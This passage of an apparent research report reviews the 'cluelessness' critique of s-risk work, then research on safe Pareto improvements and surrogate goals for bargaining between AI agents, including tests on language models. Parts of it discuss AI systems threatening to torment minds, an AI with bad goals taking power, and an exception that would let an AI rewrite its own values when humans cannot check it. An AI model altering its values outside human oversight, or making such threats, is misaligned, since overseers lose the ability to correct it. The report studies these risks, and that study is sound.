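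DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises and a conclusion. In plain words:

1. To be justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we have to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of two actions' consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank either one higher, or to rank them equal.
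3. Our understanding of any two actions' consequences is that coarse.
4. Therefore we are not justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

The first premise is normative, in that it sets a standard for good reasons. It rules out backing digital-mind advocacy merely because spreading compassion is the kind of thing that usually helps. An advocate also needs some reason to think that it will make the world better when all its effects are counted.

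The second premise is conceptual, and DiGiovanni directs it against both precise expected values and rough best guesses. DiGiovanni objects that precise values are arbitrary, not that they are hard to produce. An advocate who puts the chance of a backfire at 2% has no reason to favour that figure over 1% or 6%. A best guess without numbers is no better if an equally well-informed person could fill in the missing details differently and reach the opposite verdict.

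The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is largely empirical. DiGiovanni asks readers to try sorting the futures that matter for digital-mind advocacy by features such as how hard it is to identify sentience, how much sympathy the public already has for AI systems, and how cooperative those systems are. Even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of future, each still vague. In one kind, nobody can tell which systems feel anything, most people want AI under tight human control, and systems with bad goals cooperate more with those who treat them well. Whether advocacy helps in these futures depends on how much more the systems cooperate, among many other things.

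The possibilities people do think of may also be a biased sample. Someone eager to act may notice reasons for acting, and most people pick up ideas from their friends and from whatever they happen to read. Altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of an action, so they will probably discover more.

In a discussion of the 2026 summary, DiGiovanni wrote that we are "probably" clueless at present about how any two actions compare, and that much better evidence and models might one day allow some comparisons. The argument also doesn't imply that nothing matters, since people can still have reasons to be honest and compassionate that don't depend on total consequences.

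### Beliefs without single numbers

Philosophers who reject precise probabilities often represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, each of which is defensible given the same evidence. The person's beliefs are imprecise because the evidence doesn't show which distribution is right.

Suppose a campaign for digital minds could affect two bad outcomes. In outcome A, an indifferent civilisation creates digital minds that suffer. The campaign probably makes this less likely, but it could provoke a backlash. In outcome B, an AI with bad goals takes power and causes even more suffering. Public sympathy for digital minds might help it take power, or might make such systems more cooperative. The numbers are invented, and doing nothing has a value of 0.

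| | Value | Change in probability, in percentage points | Effect on expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | −100 | −2 to +0.5 | −0.5 to +2 |
| Outcome B | −300 | −0.2 to +0.4 | −1.2 to +0.6 |
| Total | | | −1.7 to +2.6 |

The most pessimistic member of the committee thinks the campaign raises the chance of A by 0.5 points and of B by 0.4 points, which gives −0.5 − 1.2, or −1.7. The most optimistic member gets 2 + 0.6, or 2.6.

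DiGiovanni compares actions using the maximality rule. Under this rule, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The campaign has a positive expected value under some distributions and a negative one under others, so it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

The two aren't equally good either. If they were, any small bonus would make the campaign better. But with a guaranteed extra benefit of 0.1, the campaign's expected value would range from −1.6 to 2.7, and the rule still couldn't rank it. So weak evidence in the campaign's favour can't settle the matter.

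Research doesn't easily settle whether the campaign helps overall. Even if a study proved that the campaign never makes B more likely, the range would shrink to between −0.5 and 2.6, which still includes zero. To rule out zero, the campaign's supporters would also have to show that it always makes A less likely.

One could object that the ends of these ranges are as arbitrary as any single number. DiGiovanni agrees that they are imperfect and that the true boundaries are vague, but defends the set as the least bad way to describe a vague state of mind. This defense seems fair when the alternative is a single number, but the vagueness matters later because some of the proposed solutions depend on where the boundaries are.

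### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts a standard answer to worries about unforeseeable effects. Almost anything we do changes who will exist over the coming thousands of years, so it may lead to some disaster, but it may equally well prevent one. These two possibilities cancel out in expectation, leaving only the effects we can estimate.

We can assume that effects cancel out when we have no reason to expect them in one direction rather than the other. A march for digital minds may hold up traffic and so change which children people conceive, but this is no more likely to produce a future tyrant than to prevent one. Sympathy for AI systems is different because we have specific reasons to fear that it will help the wrong system take power and to hope that it will encourage cooperation. These effects would cancel out only if the reasons on each side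 were equally strong, which we would have to argue for.

DiGiovanni adds that each discovery ought to change our view of what remains undiscovered. Suppose an advocate has assumed that the campaign's unknown effects sum to zero, and then learns of the worry about AI takeover. There may be more harms of this kind to find, or the advocate may have already found the worst one. It is unclear which way to adjust the assumption, but there is now little reason to keep it at exactly zero. One reader answered that if new information reveals a bias, we should correct for it and carry on. DiGiovanni replied that the information gives reasons to correct in several directions at once. DiGiovanni has the stronger position, because zero is as precise an estimate as any other and needs to be justified.

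### Guesses that beat chance

Gregory Lewis, who defended acting on probabilities of one in a million, thinks our guesses about which actions are better only need to be slightly more accurate than chance. Forecasters beat chance on hard political questions, and he sees judging actions as a similar task.

If the expected benefit of acting on a guess is (2q − 1)S, where q is the chance that the guess is right and S is the suffering at stake, then a guess with a 51% chance of being right is worth 0.02S. That is a great deal if S is astronomical. But nobody has ever checked a guess about an action's total consequences. The forecasting record is weak evidence that q is above one half. DiGiovanni cites biases in which possibilities occur to us, and the results of explicit models, as evidence on the other side, and sees no principled way to weigh these against each other. If the most we can say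 is that q lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the expected benefit lies between −0.1S and +0.1S. A larger S widens that range, which still includes zero.

Lewis's analogy is weak for s-risks in particular. The forecasting studies tested whether people could predict events, not whether they could tell what difference an action would make.

Others reply that we have to choose something, so we may as well go with our best guess. DiGiovanni agrees that we have to choose, but says this gives us no impartial reason for either option, because it doesn't show which one does more good.

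A more technical version of this complaint is called a money pump. Suppose a donor holds the campaign with its 0.1 bonus. Maximality permits swapping it for doing nothing, because the two are incomparable. It then permits swapping doing nothing for the campaign without the bonus. The donor ends up with the same campaign and a certain loss of 0.1. DiGiovanni answers that this argument relies on a principle called decision-tree separability, roughly that people should ignore their earlier choices when making the next one. A donor who remembers the first swap can refuse the second. Even if the money pump did show that we ought to rank all our options, it wouldn't show which one should rank highest.

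### Rules of thumb

Perhaps we can follow simple rules, such as promoting peace and careful thought, without estimating total consequences. Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who knew nothing of computers or nuclear weapons. It would still have been sensible for that person to promote world peace, wisdom and good institutions, and Tomasik took this as a sign that it is sensible today.

DiGiovanni answers in the 2025 essays that these rules worked because familiar social and economic forces still shaped human societies over the next two centuries. Those forces may not govern superintelligent AI and space settlement. If animals count, an altruist in the example who helped to make civilisation more stable and prosperous may have increased total suffering, because that civilisation made factory farming possible.

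Another argument for simple rules is that long chains of reasoning have more places to go wrong, so the direct effects of an action should matter most. But there may be many more indirect effects than direct ones. If each extra step halves the probability of an effect but doubles the number of possible effects, the effects five steps away carry as much total weight as those one step away. The simplicity of a prediction is a good reason to trust it, but it doesn't show that the effects we failed to predict are small in total.

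Vinding (2022) argued for robust strategies before DiGiovanni's series, in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*. He points out that chess players can't foresee how a game will unfold, but they know it is a bad idea to lose pieces for nothing. Politicians, athletes and engineers also find good strategies for situations they can't predict in detail. Vinding concedes that these people have much narrower aims than someone trying to help all sentient beings. He expects uncertainty about strategies to grow with the scale of the aim but to remain smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. He adds that many video games could be made enormously larger and players would still do well to gather resources and learn more.

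He is right that one kind of uncertainty doesn't entail the other. But chess players know which strategies work because they have finished millions of games and seen who won. DiGiovanni trusts intuition about strategies when people understand the mechanisms well and have a history of success in similar cases. Chess meets both conditions, but s-risk work meets neither. The video game's rules also stay the same as the game grows, and the player keeps their resources, whereas a movement's money and ideas can end up serving other people's goals.

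Vinding recommends building up the movement of people who want to reduce suffering, promoting concern for suffering, and promoting cooperation. Promoting concern for suffering can backfire in the same ways as campaigns for digital minds, so it is hard to class it with generally reliable aims such as not losing pieces in chess. The other two are more promising, and defenders of impartial altruism rely most on building up a movement.

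### Leaving the decision to successors

People who don't know what to do can save money, do research and recruit allies, so that someone better informed can decide later.

DiGiovanni distinguishes noisy ways of strengthening a movement from quiet ones. The noisy ways, such as building a public movement or seeking influence over AI development, change much besides the movement's strength. For example, warning about powerful AI also draws attention to it, which may attract people who want to build it as well as critics.

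Saving money and sharing research selectively are harder to fault. DiGiovanni accepts that these actions might lead successors to discover something valuable, but asks whether they do good overall, given what we know now. Other donors might copy someone who saves and so miss an opportunity that won't come again. A researcher who spends years on one type of intervention might later choose it because it is familiar, when the default would have been better.

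These harms sound far-fetched, but the intended benefit is also fairly remote, since it requires that successors keep the same values, learn something decisive and still have time to act. DiGiovanni compares the two and finds that neither clearly outweighs the other. Still, two remote possibilities need not be equally likely. The case for quiet research seems better than the case against it, and much depends on whether that impression should count for anything when some defensible probability distributions support the opposite conclusion.

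### The 2026 competition

The Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, invited people to attack the argument in the summer of 2026. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in regular prizes and up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that 76 essays came in. The judges awarded the regular prizes but not the large one, and said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. The large prize is still on offer.

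Two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in the series. The third was the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom DiGiovanni lists as a source of one of the objections to the argument, so the panel wasn't made up entirely of believers. The argument's author and a close collaborator still accept it after reading the critics, but that is only weak evidence for it, and the judges' specific objections are more informative than their verdict.

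### Tossing a coin

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won first prize with an argument that maximality itself allows us to prefer some actions to others. An example with invented payoffs shows how the argument works. Suppose a donor doesn't know whether wider public sympathy for AI systems would reduce suffering, and can say only that the probability p that it would is between 1% and 99%. The donor could pay for a campaign that encourages sympathy, a campaign that warns people not to be fooled by machines that only seem to suffer, or a small project that does some good in either case.

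| | Sympathy would help | Sympathy wouldn't help | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy campaign | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Warning campaign | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Small project | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between the campaigns | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 |

The sympathy campaign beats the small project if p is above 40%, and the warning campaign does if p is below 60%. Neither campaign can therefore be ranked against the small project under maximality. But at every value of p, at least one campaign is worth 5 or more, so the small project is never the best choice.

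If the donor tosses a fair coin to pick a campaign, the expected value is half of 10p plus half of 10(1 − p), which is 5 whatever p is. Tossing the coin is better than the small project under every distribution, so the donor is justified in preferring it, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is false.

This result holds beyond the example. Under some technical conditions, whenever an action isn't best under any distribution in the set, some way of randomising among the alternatives does better than it under all of them. Thornley advises donors to avoid actions that are never best and, rather than randomise, to choose one that is the sole best option under at least one distribution. They can find one by writing down the probabilities they would give if forced to, and maximising expected value.

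No real project is worth exactly 4 whatever happens, so Thornley also needs real actions that are never best. His example is a $5 donation to a charity that grants children's wishes. It is hard to see how any amount of thought could show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01.

Clifton called the argument neat but wasn't persuaded that it gives much guidance. An action can be the best under one distribution and terrible under another, so he is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral considerations. He also suspects that the test with neighbouring amounts would rule out nearly everything. Thornley grants that it might rule out even giving away all one's money at a particular moment, since a millisecond earlier or later would do as well. Oddly, once the coin has landed, the donor is left with one of the two campaigns, and neither is better than the small project.

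The argument seems to refute the conclusion in its strictest form, since some comparisons can still be made if people can randomise. But it helps little with the choice between the digital-mind campaign and doing nothing. The campaign is best under the distribution that gives it a value of 2.6, and doing nothing is best under the one that gives the campaign a value of −1.7, so Thornley's rule permits both.

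The coin is also less useful when projects can backfire. If each campaign in the table is worth −10 instead of 0 when it is the wrong one, tossing the coin is worth 0 on average, which is 4 less than the small project. This version is closer to the real problem, because the worry about s-risk work is that it can do as much harm as good.

### Preferring by degrees

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) accepts imprecise probabilities but rejects the maximality rule, because it lets a single conflicting probability distribution block any preference. The essay shared second prize with one on bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about. Vinding had entered under a pseudonym because he knew the judges.

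Vinding's starkest example is an action meant to help a group of beings who otherwise face torture for life. Its expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, the possible extra nanosecond makes the action incomparable with doing nothing. If trivial evidence then ruled out that nanosecond, the action would become better than doing nothing. He finds it implausible that such weak evidence should settle the comparison when all the earlier evidence made no difference to it.

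He proposes that preferences come in degrees. One simple measure, for an action whose expected value runs from a low end L below zero to a high end H above it, is:

D = (L + H) / (H − L)

D is the share of the range that lies above zero minus the share that lies below. It is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below. For the digital-mind campaign, D is (2.6 − 1.7) / (2.6 + 1.7), or about 0.2. That is a slight preference for the campaign, whereas maximality gives no preference.

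The score depends heavily on the ends of the range, which people know least about. Doubling the guess for how much the campaign could raise the chance of outcome B, from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, would lower the low end to −2.9 and D to about −0.05. The campaign would then look slightly worse than doing nothing.

DiGiovanni makes the same point more generally, seeing no reason to think that the upper end of a real action's range is further from zero than the lower end. Clifton thinks the boundaries are so fuzzy that we couldn't say whether an action is better even to some degree. Vinding replies that the scores can be vague too, and that indeterminacy would then cover a narrow band around zero instead of every case where the distributions disagree. This is an improvement for actions with lopsided ranges, but it doesn't help if most actions fall inside the band.

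More basically, Mogensen wasn't sure how a matter of degree could settle whether one action is at least as good as another, the yes-or-no question that maximality is supposed to answer.

Clifton also objects that comparing two actions by the midpoints of their ranges, as Vinding does, can give a different result because of something that neither action affects. One of Vinding's own examples shows this with two projects and four distributions. The background is some fact about the world that stays the same whichever project people choose.

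| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Project Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| X plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Y plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Project X has a higher midpoint than Y when the background is ignored, but a lower one when it is included. Vinding suggests that this reversal may be acceptable, because we care about total outcomes and the background is part of the total. That is hard to accept for s-risks, because a donor's choice between two projects on Earth shouldn't depend on whether a distant galaxy that nobody can reach contains vast suffering or none.

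Vinding doesn't insist on this formula, and he may be right that some better graded rule exists. He advises focusing mainly on research that improves our estimates and on building up flexible resources such as money and capable people, because the arguments for these seem stronger to him than the arguments against. DiGiovanni replies that side effects probably dominate for these options too, and that we understand those effects too coarsely to judge even which arguments are stronger.

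### Which s-risk work is most exposed?

DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against campaigns that try to change what whole societies care about. Their effects depend on politics, technology and the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet, and they could prevent or cause very large harms. People have already found several ways in which concern for digital minds could increase suffering, and there are probably others. A graded rule may still give such a campaign a positive score, but changing one assumption can make the score negative.

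People who care mainly about suffering avoid one source of indeterminacy. They don't need to decide how many happy lives would make up for a miserable one, so they don't need to know whether a future with both is better than an empty one. But they still have to compare the amounts of suffering in futures they can describe only in outline, and this comparison is the main source of uncertainty when those futures involve digital minds.

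The argument is weaker when researchers choose between versions of the same project. Under maximality, we compare two actions under each distribution separately, so we can rank them even if their ranges overlap almost completely. Suppose the advocates replace the message that digital lives are precious with a rule against creating minds that might suffer, and that under every distribution this change leaves the chance of outcome A the same and lowers the chance of outcome B by 0.1 percentage points. The new campaign's value then ranges from −1.4 to 2.9, so we still can't rank it against doing nothing, but it is better than the old campaign by 0.3 under every distribution.

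DiGiovanni could reply that the new message will also have unknown side effects, for instance because it persuades fewer people. That is a fair worry about any real campaign. But the two versions share most of their effects, so much of the uncertainty about them doesn't affect which is better. Work on making an intervention safer is therefore easier to defend than the decision to intervene at all.

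The third premise is least believable for extreme comparisons. Because it covers any two actions, it applies to comparing a campaign for kindness to digital minds with a campaign that encourages people to torment them for fun. DiGiovanni can condemn the second campaign on other moral grounds, but has to deny that we have good reason to expect it to cause more suffering overall than the first. Many people will be more confident that this denial is wrong than that any of the premises is true. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply from August 2026, compares such worries to radical scepticism about the external world, which is also hard to refute to a determined sceptic's satisfaction.

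DiGiovanni answers that we can't directly perceive which action has better total consequences. We have to weigh the consequences, and an intuition about the result is only as reliable as our understanding of them. This is a reasonable reply for most s-risk interventions, where intuitions conflict anyway. It is less convincing for the campaign of torment, because we would have to imagine a remote benefit large enough to outweigh the harm the campaign directly aims to cause.

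If we can compare some actions, we still need to know which ones. The researcher Richard Ngo points out that people are also unaware of many things when they make ordinary decisions, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni thinks we can't compare actions when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. If doubling a single guess changes the sign of a digital-mind campaign's score, then by that test its supporters need better evidence about side effects before they can say that it reduces suffering overall.

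## Research on preventing destructive conflict between AI systems

Some s-risk research avoids part of this difficulty by trying to change very little. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems look for agreements that reduce the damage when bargaining fails without changing each side's chance of getting what it wants. Much of the work is mathematical, so outsiders can check it, which makes it a good first test of whether specialists are making progress.

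The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* call conflict a major risk factor for s-risks. The main worry is an intentional s-risk, in which one side threatens to torment minds and then carries out the threat. Such a threat works best against someone who cares about those minds, so an AI that wants to prevent suffering gives its rivals a reason to make such threats.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how even very intelligent AI systems could fail to strike a deal, although both lose by fighting. Two systems are bargaining over a resource, and each can build a successor bound to demand 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both build their successors during that delay, the demands add up to 120% and neither side can back down. A system could promise to drop its demand if the two clashed, but a rival that knew this would demand more.

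*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that when agents can read each other's code, they can verify cooperative commitments, but aggressive commitments also become more believable and so more tempting. These arguments show that intelligence alone doesn't rule out disaster, but they don't establish how likely one is or that the damage would take the form of suffering.

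### Surrogate goals

In 2017 Baumann proposed giving an AI an extra, harmless goal that would draw threats away from what its owner cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent run his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes his agent care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about the advertisements.

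Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This is just as easy for her and just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. An AI that cares about suffering could similarly have a surrogate goal of preventing some harmless event, so that rivals would threaten to cause that event rather than to torment anyone.

The strength of the extra goal has to be about right. If the agent cares less about burnt money than about advertisements, Alice will stick with advertisements. If it cares much more about burnt money, she can extract more from it than before. If it cares equally about both, she has no reason to prefer either threat, so DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care very slightly more about burnt money.

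Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to threats. But that leaves Alice worse off, so she has a reason to resist it, for example by committing herself first. A surrogate goal doesn't change her bargaining position, and Bob doesn't have to work out how strong it is.

### The formal definition, with an example

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer turned the idea into a general theory. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off without making anyone worse off. In their setting, each player sends a delegate to play a game, and the players can jointly change the delegates' instructions beforehand.

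Call the original game Γ, and let Π(Γ) be the outcome the delegates would reach in it. The players don't know how their delegates will play, and needn't assign probabilities to it. A new game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every player i,

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ))

Here uᵢ is the player's true payoff, which may differ from the payoff the delegate pursues. The inequality has to hold for every way of playing, Π, that fits two assumptions:

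- Delegates never choose an option that is strictly dominated, meaning that some other option is better whatever the opponent does.
- Delegates play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each player's payoffs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Suppose each sends a negotiator backed by an army, with these invented payoffs (Aliceland's first):

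| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −10, −10 | 4, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If both countries make demands, they go to war. Each does better by bringing its army to the negotiation than by leaving it at home, whatever the other does, so by default both bring their armies.

Now suppose both countries bind their negotiators to come unarmed, but tell them to value every outcome as if the armies were there. If both negotiators make demands, they reach a deadlock in which each country loses only 1, though the negotiators still treat it as a loss of 10. The other outcomes keep their value, so the negotiators face a game with the same structure and make the same choices. Whenever there would have been a war, each country loses 1 instead of 10, and otherwise nothing changes. The countries can do this without agreeing on what a fair division would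 be.

The instruction to pretend is essential, because making conflict less harmful leaves both countries worse off if it makes their negotiators more reckless. Suppose each negotiator demands the desert with a probability of 1/6, which makes the other indifferent between demanding and yielding. Both then demand in one case out of 36, and each country expects a payoff of 1.67 with armies and 1.92 under the new instructions. If the countries told their negotiators the true payoff of a deadlock, the probability that makes the other indifferent would rise to 2/3. Both would then demand in four cases out of nine, and each country's expected payoff would fall to 0.67.

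### Would each side agree to it?

An arrangement that would leave everyone better off can still fail if one side prefers to stay out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when agents would each choose such an arrangement. In the paper's model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

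In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both owners get 0. An assistant that expects the other to give way will hold out for its owner's favourite slot, and if both do this, there is no meeting.

A *renegotiation program* makes the same demand as before. If the demands clash, it looks for an outcome that both sides prefer to failure, such as slot 3. But the two sides might insist on different replacements, which would recreate the original dispute. So each program lists a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's program, and a fixed rule picks an outcome that appears in both sets.

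The main theorem guarantees each player a minimum payoff, which is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. This minimum is 1 for each person in the meeting example and 0, the payoff from yielding, for each country in the desert example. If a player's program might leave someone below the minimum, then under the theorem's assumptions the player can add certain fallback outcomes to it without expecting to do any worse. If both players add them, both get at least the minimum.

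The reason is that the fallback gives the opponent no more than they would get by surrendering completely (or than they were getting already), so offering it shouldn't tempt them to bargain harder. In the desert, neither country would end up worse off than if it had yielded, a large improvement on −10. The paper also shows that players can't always count on more than this minimum.

The assumptions are demanding. Players have to choose their programs simultaneously and read each other's programs exactly. They have to choose the more accommodating program when two seem equally good, and they have to be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

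This last assumption now looks weaker. In the April 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni concedes that the 2024 program offers its fallback however aggressively the opponent bargains, so the opponent risks little by demanding more. Making the offer conditional on good behaviour should fix this, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed that the mathematics works. DiGiovanni also reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may hold even without simultaneous choices.

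### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to cases where people design the rules of an interaction but can't predict which of several stable outcomes the players will reach.

The desert example works only because both countries have an unused option, coming unarmed, and many games have no similar option. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) addresses this limitation by also letting players pay each other. The players first agree on the actions and payments that will follow from each possible result of a "token game", whose moves have no meaning of their own. Then they play the token game.

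In one example, two players lose 9 each if both refuse to back down. The token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, and 5 stays the same. Because the same rule changes every payoff, the strategic structure is preserved and the players should choose as before. If one player dares and the other swerves, the original payoffs are 5 and 1. In the token game, the second player makes a bigger concession, worth 8 to the first player, and receives a payment of 3, so the payoffs become 5 and 3.

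Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved exactly when payments make such an improvement possible and showed that a computer can find the best one efficiently. They also tested several methods on 50,000 random games at each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments in token games made improvements much more common and larger, but it also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments give them more to argue over.

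Real conflicts differ from random tables of numbers, and the method assumes that players can make binding joint commitments and pay each other without losses or limits. Still, the theory has clearly advanced since 2021. Researchers have found gaps in earlier results, proved new results and admitted mistakes, as they would in a healthy branch of mathematics.

### How promoting these agreements could backfire

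DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident that they will. Early systems, or the people in charge of them, might rule out these improvements without noticing. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

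DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because this would let an AI rewrite its own values when nobody can check what it is doing, and an AI with bad goals might abuse the exception.

A more basic danger is that people bargain harder once they know that conflict will do little damage. In the desert example, the countries might respond to the agreement by choosing more aggressive negotiators. Suppose each new negotiator demands the desert with a probability of 2/3, and the agreement then collapses, so the armies return. Each country's expected payoff would be −3.33, compared with 1.67 if nobody had proposed the agreement.

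To prevent this, an agent's demands must not depend on the agreement. Researchers haven't settled exactly what that means. One version requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its opponent hadn't joined. A stricter version requires it to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its opponent joins meets the looser condition, but it fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the opponent wouldn't join.

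If the stricter condition is necessary, an AI would probably need to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the people setting its demands would know that threats would target something they don't care about, so they would have little reason to keep those demands modest.

Oesterheld also pointed out a gap in the justification for the original theory. The new instructions are better for both countries than the default, but Aliceland might do better still by ordering its negotiator to demand the desert no matter what. If Bobbesia reasons the same way, both negotiators will demand it every time. The 2024 theorem is meant to close this gap by allowing any starting strategy, but it requires much stronger assumptions about what agents believe.

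The Center warns in its agenda that trying to stop AI systems from ruling out safe Pareto improvements could have large harmful side effects. It therefore plans to look for narrow, unmistakable errors in how models reason about bargaining, rather than change how they bargain in general. This is a sensible precaution, but the Center still has to show that correcting those errors is safe.

### Credibility between unlike agents

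A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener believes the agent has it. If Alice suspects that Bob's agent will ignore burnt money, she will choose the advertisements. The 2024 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that agents can read each other's programs and see how those programs would have responded in other circumstances. Nobody can yet read a large neural network that way, and rival developers have strong reasons to keep theirs secret.

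The agenda suggests compensating the threatener for the risk that a surrogate threat won't work. Bob's agent could respond to the burning of $100 as it would to $120 spent on advertisements. Alice would then get the same pressure for $20 less, which may be worth a small risk of failure. But a larger discount also makes it cheaper to threaten Bob.

Researchers are also looking for arrangements that need less trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. DiGiovanni asks whether it might be enough for an opponent to verify that an AI has a surrogate goal, without seeing how it would have behaved under every other agreement. This would be easier than reading a whole program, but would still require a reliable way to inspect an AI's goals.

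### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments in this area. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They wanted a model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it gave in to the ordinary threat.

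Explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Two other approaches worked much better. One was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The other split the task into three steps. The model first decides whether it faces a surrogate threat, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation with no mention of surrogate goals. (A variant with extra training for the rewriting step also did well.)

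The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and a plain prompt without step-by-step reasoning changed it by more than 10.

These results show that developers can build the required behaviour into a language model, at least when the only choice is whether to give in. But the theory's assumption about similar games doesn't hold automatically, since models given only a prompt treated equivalent threats differently. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to.

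The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better. A more serious limitation is that the experiments included no threatener. They tested whether the target responds correctly, but not whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat.

### From theorems to AI companies

In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk was drafting policies for AI companies, which it planned to turn into "concrete, practical asks" during 2026. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center discussed its proposals at a workshop in February. Outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests for unambiguously bad behaviour in models. The Center incorporated this advice into the April agenda.

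In its agenda, the Center asks companies only to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where doing so takes little effort, for instance by including good explanations of them in training data. In April the Center had not yet written its case for why companies should do this. By the summer it had published a short report on its first tests of models and was building a benchmark of how well AI systems reason about safe Pareto improvements. It said that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back.

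In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out next steps for the tests and invites others to help. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since published plans for 2027 and a post on three reasons why an agent might refuse to take part. But as of December 2026, no finished set of requests seems to have appeared, and no AI company seems to have publicly adopted a policy on safe Pareto improvements.

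Researchers elsewhere have taken some interest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) lists a March seminar talk on the subject by Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. But he is a former fellow of the Center, which funded part of the language-model experiments, so his talk is only weak evidence that independent researchers find the approach promising.

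### How much could it reduce s-risks?

Even if safe Pareto improvements were widely adopted, they might not protect the potential victims, because they are defined by the payoffs of the bargaining parties. If a rival threatens to torment minds because its target cares about them, replacing the threat with a harmless one benefits those minds too. But if two powers are indifferent to suffering and cause it as a by-product of war, neither has a reason to choose an agreement that causes less of it.

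In one of the agenda's main examples, AI systems simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. If the simulation included minds detailed enough to suffer, it could cause the kind of incidental s-risk Baumann describes. The agreement would need a separate rule against including such minds, and both sides would have to care enough to follow it.

The benefit of promoting these agreements also depends on how many AI systems would use them anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using them would prevent half of the s-risk from conflict, and that AI systems have an 80% chance of using them by default. Then 60% of the original risk remains. If the Center's work raised that chance to 82%, it would remove one more percentage point, or just under 2% of the remaining risk.

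If doubling the research effort achieved that much, s-risks from conflict would fall near the bottom of Kwa's range for tractability, which is respectable for such a young field. But nobody has evidence that it would. The theorems and experiments are evidence that these agreements could work under stated conditions. They provide much less evidence about whether the Center can make AI systems more likely to use them, which is what donors would be funding.

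## Research on malicious behaviour in language models

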